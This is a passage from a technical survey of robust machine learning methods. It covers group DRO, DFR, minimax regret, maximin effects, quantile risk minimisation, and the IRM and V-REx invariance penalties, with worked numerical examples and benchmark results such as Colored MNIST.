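DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. DFR needs group labels only for the validation data and has a single tuning parameter. But DFR has an advantage on Waterbirds because it trains on the validation set's 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains. Group DRO uses them only to choose its settings.

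*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares the two methods using the same number of minority examples for each. Group DRO generally corrected the models more strongly but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, where the original model misclassified nearly all minority examples, group DRO classified about half of them correctly and lost some accuracy on the majority.

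Medical images and records may be harder for DFR than photographs of birds. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, DFR can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Results across different subpopulation shifts

All of these benchmarks contain at least some training examples from every group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models to cover a wider range of problems. They distinguish four kinds of shift:

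- In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- In *attribute imbalance*, some attribute values are much rarer in training than others.
- In *class imbalance*, some labels are much rarer than others.
- In *attribute generalisation*, the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

Group DRO's guarantee can apply to the first three if the groups reflect the relevant attributes and labels. Attribute generalisation involves distributions outside the mixtures of the training groups, which the guarantee does not cover.

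Yang and colleagues' main results are for training and validation data without attribute labels, so group DRO can use only the classes as groups. These figures therefore do not test the method in its original form. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 66.2% for DFR, which also had to balance classes instead of groups. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO reached 74.7%, compared with 41.7% for ERM. On the three datasets with new attribute values, group DRO was 3.9 points worse than ERM on NICO++, 0.4 worse on ImageNetBG and 3.4 better on Living17. Across all algorithms, Yang and colleagues find consistent gains for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance and none for attribute generalisation.

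They also examined which part of the network needs balanced data. Using balanced data only for the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 points under class imbalance, but had no effect under attribute imbalance. Under attribute imbalance, using balanced data to learn the features instead improved it by 1.1 points. The claim that ERM already learns good enough features therefore holds for some shifts but not for others.

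Worst-group accuracy can also mislead when it is the only score. Across the trained models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct. A diagnostic model can find more of the ill patients in a rare group by flagging more people, but then a larger share of the people it flags are healthy.

### Missing or wrong group labels

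Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for the patients or images the trained model classifies. Collecting these labels can be expensive. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those that use group labels in training, those that use them only for validation and those that use none.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses group labels only for validation. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear several times. The first model is expected to rely on the spurious pattern, so its errors should come mainly from the small groups. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT averaged 74.1%, hardly better than ERM and below simple class reweighting, although it used the same labelled validation data.

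Group labels in the validation set matter a great deal. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and by 19.7 for JTT. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with labelled validation groups and 40.6% without them, the latter being about what ERM achieved in 2019. In the same comparison, DISC reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds without any group labels, close to the 89.9% of group DRO.

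Yang and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no information about attributes, which is to select the model with the highest accuracy in its worst *class*. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points when models were selected by overall accuracy. On CelebA, the gap with worst-class selection was still 5.0 points.

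Wrong group labels are less damaging if they correlate with the right ones. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the attribute "male". They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it was trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. There would have been no reason to expect this gain over ERM if none of the recorded attributes had been related to gender.

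### Recent extensions and language models

Several newer methods enlarge the uncertainty set. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group. One way to write such a set is

$$\Big\{\sum_gq_gP'_g:\ D(P'_g,P_g)\le\rho_g\Big\},$$

which puts a ball of radius $\rho_g$, like those in the first section, around each group's distribution. The worst case is again a single group, now under the least favourable distribution near the one observed. This covers small changes in the patients within a group, but the user has to choose a radius for each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also starts from the mixture set and replaces it with hierarchical sets.

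Jeong and colleagues keep the group distributions but train several classifiers. In their method, MEDRO, all groups share one feature extractor, and each group has its own output layer, or head. With $R_{i,j}$ as the risk of head $i$ on data from group $j$, the objective is

$$\sum_iR_{i,i}+\gamma\,\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}.$$

Here $\gamma$ balances the two terms and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in anchor regression. The first term trains each head to do well on its own group, and the second limits the error when a head receives data from another group. The method can average the outputs of all heads to predict on new data. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.4% on CelebA and 86.3% on Waterbirds, which is 3.7 and 2.2 points above group DRO, though the gain on Waterbirds is about the size of the variation between runs. The uncertainty set includes every pair of head and group, so the paper describes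 it as larger, but it adds no new populations because every $R_{i,j}$ is still a risk under a training distribution.

*RobustDebias* (2026) applies distributionally robust optimisation to reduce bias in language models, using demographic subpopulations as groups. For example, a sentence with gendered language belongs to the gender subpopulation, and one with religious terms belongs to the religion subpopulation.

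*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to reinforcement learning, where a language model is rewarded for solving problems. The method groups problems by difficulty, which it estimates from pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It updates the groups as the model improves. A second set of weights determines how many attempts each group receives within a fixed computing budget. In one run with a four-billion-parameter model, more than 80% of the budget went to difficulty levels that contained less than 20% of the data. Because the groups change during training, the uncertainty set changes too, and the convergence theorem for fixed groups does not apply.

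## When the highest loss is the wrong target

Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, but a group can have the highest loss even if the model fits it well. Its outcomes may be harder to predict, for example because one hospital treats a more varied mix of patients. No model could then bring that group's loss down to the level of the others, and trying to do so can greatly increase the other groups' losses.

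Suppose a model must predict the same number $c$ for everyone in two groups. The outcome has mean 0 and variance 1 in group 1, and mean 2 and variance 9 in group 2. The risks are

$$R_1(c)=c^2+1,\qquad R_2(c)=(c-2)^2+9.$$

The second risk is larger for every $c$ below 3, so minimising the larger risk gives $c=2$. The *regret* in a group is the risk minus the lowest risk the same class of models can attain there. The lowest risks are 1 and 9, so the regrets are $c^2$ and $(c-2)^2$, and minimising the larger regret gives $c=1$.

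| Prediction | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=2$ (lowest worst-case risk) | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| $c=1$ (lowest worst-case regret) | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from $c=1$ to $c=2$ lowers the risk in group 2 by 1 and raises it in group 1 by 3. Group 1 has no influence on the group DRO solution here, since the prediction would still be 2 if the group's mean were anywhere between about $-0.8$ and 4.8. In the training algorithm of the previous section, the weight of group 2 would approach 1.

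With equal variances of 1, the two targets agree on $c=1$. As the variance in group 2 rises to 5, the group DRO prediction moves steadily from 1 to 2, and it stays at 2 for larger variances. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove a general version for environments with the same covariate distribution. The noisiest environment's regression function minimises the highest risk if its noise variance is at least the noise variance of each other environment plus the mean squared difference between the two regression functions. In the example, this threshold is $1+2^2=5$.

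### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to replace risk by regret in the worst-case objective:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[R_P(f)-\inf_{g}R_P(g)\Big].$$

In their example, one distribution always yields 0.1 and another yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives risks of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.03 lower for 0.6, but its worst regret is 0.21, compared with only 0.03 for 0.3.

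The method requires an estimate of the lowest attainable loss in each group, which usually means fitting a separate model to each one. This can be difficult in a small group, where a flexible model may fit the noise and make the attainable loss look lower than it is.

Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee concerns test distributions that reweight the training distribution. If no reweighting multiplies a probability by more than $B$, then with high probability the fitted model's worst regret exceeds the best attainable worst regret by at most order $B/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the bound improves to order $B/n$. Covering a group that makes up 1% of the training data can require $B=100$, so the bound is still loose for rare groups.

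Freni and colleagues prove that a bound on the regret in every training group also holds for any mixture of the groups. As before, the risk in a mixture with weights $q_g$ is the weighted average of the group risks. The lowest attainable risk there is at least the weighted average of the lowest group risks, because one model cannot do better than a separate model for each group. Subtracting the two gives

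$$\mathrm{Regret}_{\mathrm{mix}}(f)\ \le\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Regret}_g(f)\ \le\ \max_g\mathrm{Regret}_g(f).$$

In the two-group example, an equal mixture has a regret of 1 at $c=2$, while the group regrets average 2.

### Maximin explained variance

The benchmark can also be a trivial prediction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, consider linear models $Y=X^\top b_g+\varepsilon$ whose coefficients $b_g$ vary between groups, while the covariates have the same second-moment matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb E[XX^\top]$ everywhere. They measure how much a predictor improves on predicting zero:

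$$V_g(b)=\mathbb E_g[Y^2]-\mathbb E_g\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]=2\,b^\top\Sigma b_g-b^\top\Sigma b.$$

The noise variance appears in both expectations and cancels. The *maximin effects* are the coefficients that maximise the smallest $V_g(b)$ over the groups.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this vector is the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the $b_g$, with squared distance measured as $b^\top\Sigma b$. For one covariate with variance 1 and group slopes of 1 and 3, the maximin slope is 1, which explains a variance of 1 in the first group and 5 in the second. If the group slopes are $-1$ and 3, the hull contains zero and the maximin slope is zero, because any positive slope would increase the error in the first group and any negative slope would increase it in the second. Minimax regret would give the midpoint, a slope of 1, which makes the squared error in the first group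 3 higher than a slope of zero would.

Another of their examples has two independent covariates with variance 1. The first always has coefficient 1, and the coefficient of the second is spread evenly between $-4$ and 6. Pooled least squares gives both covariates a coefficient of 1. The explained variance of this fit averages 2 but falls to $-8$ when the second coefficient is $-4$. The maximin solution uses only the first covariate, and its explained variance is always 1.

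The method therefore retains effects that all groups share, and adding a group either leaves the solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero solution as a warning that an ordinary regression may mislead, because the regression's predictions could correlate negatively with the outcome in some group. The solution also depends on the choice of zero point. In the constant example, the method predicts 0, the mean of group 1. If we measured outcomes as deviations from 2, it would predict group 2's mean instead. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume centred outcomes.

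One test of the maximin estimator used ten years of minute-by-minute prices to forecast the next return of the euro–dollar exchange rate from the last five returns of 12 financial futures. The model had 60 covariates and more than half a million training observations. Least squares fitted the start of the training period very well but did much worse on later data. The maximin estimator, trained on three consecutive blocks of equal length, performed more evenly and did about as well on test data as on training data. The blocks were chosen fairly arbitrarily, so the method needs less knowledge of the groups than one might expect. But when the groups are unknown, the theory requires the coefficients to stay constant within some of the blocks.

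*Magging* (2014) gives a simpler way to compute the maximin effects: fit each group separately and average the fits with suitable weights. Averaging can fail when the covariate distributions differ between groups. Freni and colleagues give an example with three environments. In two of them, 90% of the covariate values are positive and the slopes are 3 and 2. In the third, 90% are negative and the slope is $-3$. The average of the three lines with the lowest worst-case squared error is a flat line, with an error of 49. A predictor with slope 2.4 for positive values and $-2.4$ for negative ones has a worst-case error of 18.28.

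### Three targets in one random forest

A random forest averages many regression trees, each of which divides the covariate space into regions (leaves) and predicts a constant in each. Freni and colleagues change the constants. Their *maximum risk minimisation* (MaxRM) forest grows each tree as usual and then chooses all leaf values together to minimise the highest risk over the training environments. For a fixed set of leaves this is a convex problem:

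$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\ z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad R_e(\theta)\le z\ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $\theta$ contains the leaf values. The risk can be the mean squared error, the regret, or the *negative reward*, which is minus the explained variance above. Switching between them only subtracts a constant from each environment's squared error. The method needs outcomes and an environment label for every training observation. For regret it also needs a separate tree in each environment.

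In a simulation with three environments, the forest trained on squared error reduced the highest error from 24.88 to 16.75, close to the theoretical optimum of 16.58. The pooled error rose from 12.82 to 13.65. Re-optimising all leaf values after every candidate split gave nearly the same accuracy but took 39 seconds instead of 1.

The choice of risk also affects which environments the guarantee covers. If the covariate distribution never changes, the bounds on regret and negative reward extend to any environment whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones, whatever its noise. The regret bound also requires the model class to contain these averages. The bound on squared error extends to these environments only if the noise variance is constant. In the constant example, suppose a new group has mean 1.5 and variance 20. The regret at $c=1$ is 0.25, within the bound of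 1, but the risk at $c=2$ is 20.25, more than twice the worst training risk of 9.

Freni and colleagues then predicted house values in California, treating each county as an environment. They divided the 25 largest counties into five regional folds, trained on 20 of them and recorded the highest mean squared error among the five held-out counties.

| Held-out fold | Standard forest | MaxRM, squared error | MaxRM, regret | MaxRM, negative reward |
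|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 |

The squared-error version beat the standard forest in four folds, significantly in three of them. It also did better in 126 of 200 random selections of five test counties. The regret version had the lowest error only in fold II. The negative-reward version did worst in the other four folds, which is consistent with its tendency to shrink predictions towards zero.

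This comparison favours the squared-error version, because the score was also squared error. Noise probably differed little between counties, since forests tested in their own county had similar errors. The results therefore support worst-case training on these data, but they are a weak test of regret. A group DRO neural network did worse than the standard forest in every fold, though the network may be the cause rather than the objective.

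### Using unlabelled data from the new environment

A hospital that considers adopting a model usually has patient records before it has outcomes for the new task. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses such records for classification. The mixtures in ordinary group DRO include some whose patients look nothing like those of the new hospital. The conditional version fixes the covariate distribution at the one observed there, $Q_X$, and lets only the relation to the outcome vary:

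$$\Big\{Q:\ X\sim Q_X,\quad Q(y\mid x)=\sum_g q_g\,P_g(y\mid x)\Big\}.$$

This set contains the new hospital's distribution if the distribution of its outcomes given the covariates is a mixture of the training hospitals' conditional distributions, with the same weights for every patient. This condition cannot be verified from unlabelled records, however many there are. The method needs labelled data from each training environment and a large unlabelled sample from the new one, and it must compute a separate predictor for each new hospital.

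*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives an earlier method for regression. Its robust predictor is a weighted average of the training environments' outcome models, and the unlabelled records help determine the weights. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) explains that, for linear models, these weights depend on the target covariate distribution.

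Suppose one hospital's model predicts 1 for surgical patients and 3 for medical patients, and a second hospital's model predicts 3 and 1. If the new hospital has equal numbers of surgical and medical patients, the maximin predictor weights the two models equally and predicts 2 for everyone. If 60% of the new patients are surgical, the first model's weight rises to 0.7, and the predictions become 1.6 for surgical patients and 2.4 for medical patients. The guaranteed explained variance is then 3.84, compared with 3.2 for the equal average.

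*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar framework to data from a single source by treating subsamples as separate sources. This protects against changes in the subsamples' proportions.

### A high quantile instead of the maximum

Even if noise is equal everywhere, the worst environment may be so unusual that planning for it makes little sense. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws from a common distribution $\mathbb Q$. They look for the predictor with the lowest risk level $t$ that holds in a proportion $\alpha$ of environments:

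$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr_{e\sim\mathbb Q}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ this minimises the median risk, and at $\alpha=1$ it becomes the worst-case problem, apart from environments that have probability zero. The quantile interpretation of anchor regression required either the data or the environment means to be normally distributed. Here the distribution can have any form, but the training and future environments must come from the same distribution. A hospital network that expands into a country with a different health system would violate this assumption.

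The algorithm estimates the quantile by computing the risk in each training environment and smoothing these values into a continuous distribution. The upper tail of this distribution extends beyond the highest training risk. If the risks are roughly normal across environments, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, the objective is $\mu_f+z_\alpha\sigma_f$, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 2.33 for $\alpha=0.99$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore puts more weight on differences in risk between environments.

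Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of observations per environment both grow. With few hospitals, the estimate of a high quantile is unreliable. For a fixed predictor, there is a 59% chance that none of five randomly drawn hospitals belongs to the worst tenth. It takes 29 hospitals to reduce this chance below 5%.

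The method was tested on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera is an environment. The task is to identify the species in each photograph. Of the cameras, 243 are used for training and 48 for testing. The table shows the loss across the test cameras.

| Training | Mean | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
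| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training at $\alpha=0.9$ gave the lowest 90% quantile and training at $\alpha=0.99$ the lowest maximum, as intended. The lower mean is more surprising, since ERM minimises the average loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test and training cameras may come from different distributions.

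A quantile of the losses does not separate noise from poor fit. At $\alpha=0.9$ the method can ignore a noisy tenth of the environments, but if a third are noisy, they still determine the objective.

### When the absolute loss matters

Worst-case risk is a sensible target if the loss measures harm and the aim is to limit harm to the worst-affected group. An undetected kidney injury harms a patient just as much if it was hard to predict. In the constant example, someone with this aim should choose $c=2$ and accept the higher loss in group 1, because that group's loss of 5 is well below 9. A bound on regret also cannot show that a model is safe enough to use, since a model with a regret of 1 could have a risk of 2 or 10.

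Regret can also give too much weight to a group in which some model does exceptionally well. Agarwal and Zhang illustrate this with three models and two distributions:

| Model | Risk, distribution 1 | Risk, distribution 2 | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly above 0.5 | slightly above 0.5 |

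Minimax regret selects B, although C is almost as good under the first distribution and far better under the second. Regret under the first distribution is measured against A's perfect score, which neither B nor C comes close to, so the tiny difference between them there determines the choice. For Agarwal and Zhang, the right choice is arguably C, which minimises the worst risk.

Finally, regret excludes any error that the recorded covariates cannot explain, even if better data could reduce it. Suppose 8 of the 9 units of variance in group 2 come from a laboratory value that its hospital does not record. The regret at $c=2$ is zero, but recording that value and using it in the prediction would reduce the group's risk from 9 to 1. The high risk is a reason to collect better data, which would help group 2 far more than any choice of $c$.

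## Penalties on differences between environments: IRM and V-REx

Minimax regret and quantile objectives change how much each training environment counts, but they do not check whether the relation a model relies on is the same in every environment. Invariance penalties add this check to the training loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates the approach with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another, grass predicts cows well in both. But the strength of the relation differs, which suggests that it could weaken or disappear elsewhere.

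### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Training is a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E.$$

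The constraint requires a single $w$ to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every training environment. With squared loss or cross-entropy, this holds exactly when $\mathbb E_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in all environments for every feature value $h$ that they share. IRM therefore equalises the conditional mean of the outcome given the features, but the spread of the outcome around that mean and the risk may still differ between environments.

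Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=X_1+\varepsilon_2,\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_3.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_3$ has variance 1, while $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the least-squares coefficients for each choice of covariates.

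| Covariates | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, so IRM keeps $X_1$ and discards $X_2$. Least squares on the pooled data relies almost entirely on $X_2$, so its predictions fail in any environment where something disturbs $X_2$.

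### The practical version, IRMv1

The two-level problem is hard to solve because checking the constraint means training a new classifier in every environment for each candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues show why replacing the constraint with a penalty on the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment fails. Suppose the representation in the example multiplies $X_2$ by $c$. When $\sigma^2=10$, the best coefficient on $cX_2$ is $0.91/c$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, even though $c=0$ is the solution we want.

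They instead fix the classifier as multiplication by 1 and let the representation $f$ produce the whole prediction. The penalty measures how much each environment's risk would change if one rescaled all predictions slightly:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is *IRMv1*, the version that researchers generally use. At $\lambda=0$ it is ERM. With squared loss the derivative is $2\,\mathbb E_e[f(X)(f(X)-Y)]$, so the penalty is zero exactly when the average product of prediction and residual is zero in every environment. For $f=aX_1+cX_2$ in the example, that average is

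$$\sigma^2\big[(a+c)(a+c-1)+c(c-1)\big]+c^2.$$

It can be zero at both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $c=0$, and then $a$ must be 0 or 1. The choice $a=1$ has the lower risk, so for large $\lambda$ IRMv1 finds the causal predictor.

The zero predictor always satisfies the condition, and only the ordinary loss term rules it out. The penalty is non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. The condition is also a single equation per environment, which is much weaker than requiring the conditional means to be equal for every feature value.

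### Equal risks and negative weights

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the risks themselves. Their method, *V-REx*, minimises

$$\sum_{e}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

The sum of the risks is $m$ times their mean, so the objective is equivalent to the mean risk plus a multiple of the variance. At $\beta=0$ it is ERM, and as $\beta\to\infty$ it forces the risks to be equal. Making them equal may require *raising* the risk in the easiest environment.

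The motivation comes from a related objective, *MM-REx*, which extends group DRO. Instead of keeping the group weights $q_e$ at zero or above, MM-REx lets each one fall to $-\eta$:

$$\max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\ q_e\ge-\eta}\ \sum_eq_eR_e(f)=(1+m\eta)\max_eR_e(f)-\eta\sum_eR_e(f).$$

With two environments, the MM-REx objective equals the higher risk plus $\eta$ times the gap between the risks. If the risks are 0.2 and 0.4, the group DRO objective is 0.4, while MM-REx with $\eta=1$ weights the risks by $-1$ and 2, which gives 0.6. This is the risk extrapolated from the first environment through the second and the same distance beyond it. If a predictor has equal risks in both environments, its extrapolated risk is the same at every distance.

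As in group DRO, each set of weights corresponds to a weighted sum of the training distributions. But if some weights are negative, the sum can give some outcomes negative probability, and then no real environment matches it. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

They also prove that equal risks can identify causal coefficients in linear models with squared loss. The result assumes that the data include all direct causes of $Y$, that environments arise from interventions on the covariates, and that the noise in $Y$ is constant. It also requires three different interventions on each covariate, because two may not be enough. For example, if $Y=X+\varepsilon_Y$, with noise of variance 1, and an intervention sets $X$ to $x$, then the predictor $bX$ has risk $(1-b)^2x^2+1$. The risks at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ are equal for every $b$, but adding a third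 value such as $x=2$ makes all three equal only at $b=1$.

IRM and V-REx also behave differently under pure covariate shift. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in every environment, the full input, used as the representation, satisfies IRM's constraint, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. V-REx still penalises a model that fits one environment worse than another.

### Colored MNIST

Most of the debate about these penalties refers to *Colored MNIST*, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They generate each example in four steps:

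1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label $y$.
3. Copy $y$ to a colour variable $z$, and flip $z$ with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if $z=1$ and green if $z=0$.

A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy in every environment but no more, because a random quarter of the digits have labels that contradict their shape. When colour and shape predict different labels in training, colour is more often correct, so minimising the average error means following colour.

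Group DRO does not solve this problem, because a colour classifier has an accuracy of 80% in its worst training environment, compared with 75% for a shape classifier. Group DRO therefore favours colour, as ERM does. MM-REx with $\eta=7$ covers the test environment because it allows negative weights. Weights of $-7$ on the environment with flip probability 0.1 and 8 on the one with 0.2 give a flip probability of $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$, the same as in the test environment. MM-REx also allows these two weights to be swapped, which would give an impossible flip probability of $-0.6$.

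If risk is measured by error rate, the colour classifier's errors of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape classifier's errors add up to 0.5 and have zero variance. The V-REx objective would therefore be lower for shape than for colour once $\beta$ exceeds 80, although the threshold differs for the smooth loss used in training.

The table gives the accuracies in per cent that Arjovsky and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues report for small neural networks.

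| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ceiling for shape alone | 75 | 75 |

No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy on the training data, so ERM and group DRO must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. All three penalties achieve most of the accuracy possible from shape alone, and the differences between them are within the variation across runs.

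These scores depend on information that a real user would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings to maximise its lowest accuracy across the training *and test* environments. Krueger and colleagues then used the same settings for V-REx. On benchmarks where models are selected without test data, the advantage over ERM largely disappears, as discussed in a later section.

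Krueger and colleagues also made three harder versions, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour differs between the training environments as well. V-REx beat IRMv1 in all three. They then tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, V-REx did better than chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials in the three versions, while IRMv1 never did. V-REx thus has an advantage under covariate shift, but most settings failed for both methods.

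Results on Colored MNIST also depend on how its environments are constructed. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another coloured version of MNIST, with two colours per label. It divided the data into environments in two ways, one with a fixed colour for each label within an environment and the other with colour ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, although a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

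### Why unequal noise misleads V-REx

Like group DRO, V-REx does not distinguish a poor fit from outcomes that are hard to predict. In the constant example of the previous section, with group means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1 and 9, the risks of predicting $c$ differ by $4c-12$, so their variance is $4(c-3)^2$. Minimising the V-REx objective gives

$$c=\frac{1+6\beta}{1+2\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | $c$ | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 |
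|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 (same as group DRO) | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| $\to\infty$ | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Beyond $\beta=0.5$, a stronger penalty raises the risk in both groups. The prediction moves past the mean of group 2 because the only remaining way to narrow the gap between the two risks is to make a good prediction worse. Group DRO instead chooses $c=2$. IRMv1 does not solve this example either. The best constants in the two groups are 0 and 2, so its penalty is zero only at $c=0$.

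Unequal noise can also make V-REx choose the wrong covariate. In the chain from $X_1$ through $Y$ to $X_2$, the predictor $aX_1+cX_2$ has risk

$$\big[(1-a-c)^2+(1-c)^2\big]\sigma^2+c^2.$$

The risks at $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ are equal only if $a=0$ and $c=1$. V-REx with a large $\beta$ therefore predicts from the effect alone. Its risk is 1 in both training environments, but it would be 100 if the noise in $X_2$ had variance 100. V-REx penalises the causal predictor because its risks, 10 and 20, differ. Replacing risk by regret would not help, because the lowest attainable risks with both covariates are 0.91 and 0.95, so the causal predictor's regrets are 9.1 and 19.0.

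IRM finds the causal predictor here because it compares conditional means, which do not depend on the amount of noise. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx also performed poorly when noise differed between environments. V-REx is a reasonable choice only if the outcome is about equally predictable in every environment. Researchers should check this before training on data from hospitals with different case mixes or laboratories.

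### How many environments IRM needs

IRM can detect that a relation varies between environments only if it varies between the training environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation that satisfies IRM's constraint in more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently diverse training environments also satisfies it in all other environments. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, or the number of independent features it keeps. With 100 inputs and rank 10, this requires more than 100 environments. They call the result pessimistic, since two environments were enough in Colored MNIST.

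Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a sharper condition for classification. In their model the label is $y=\pm1$, and it comes with two sets of hidden features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

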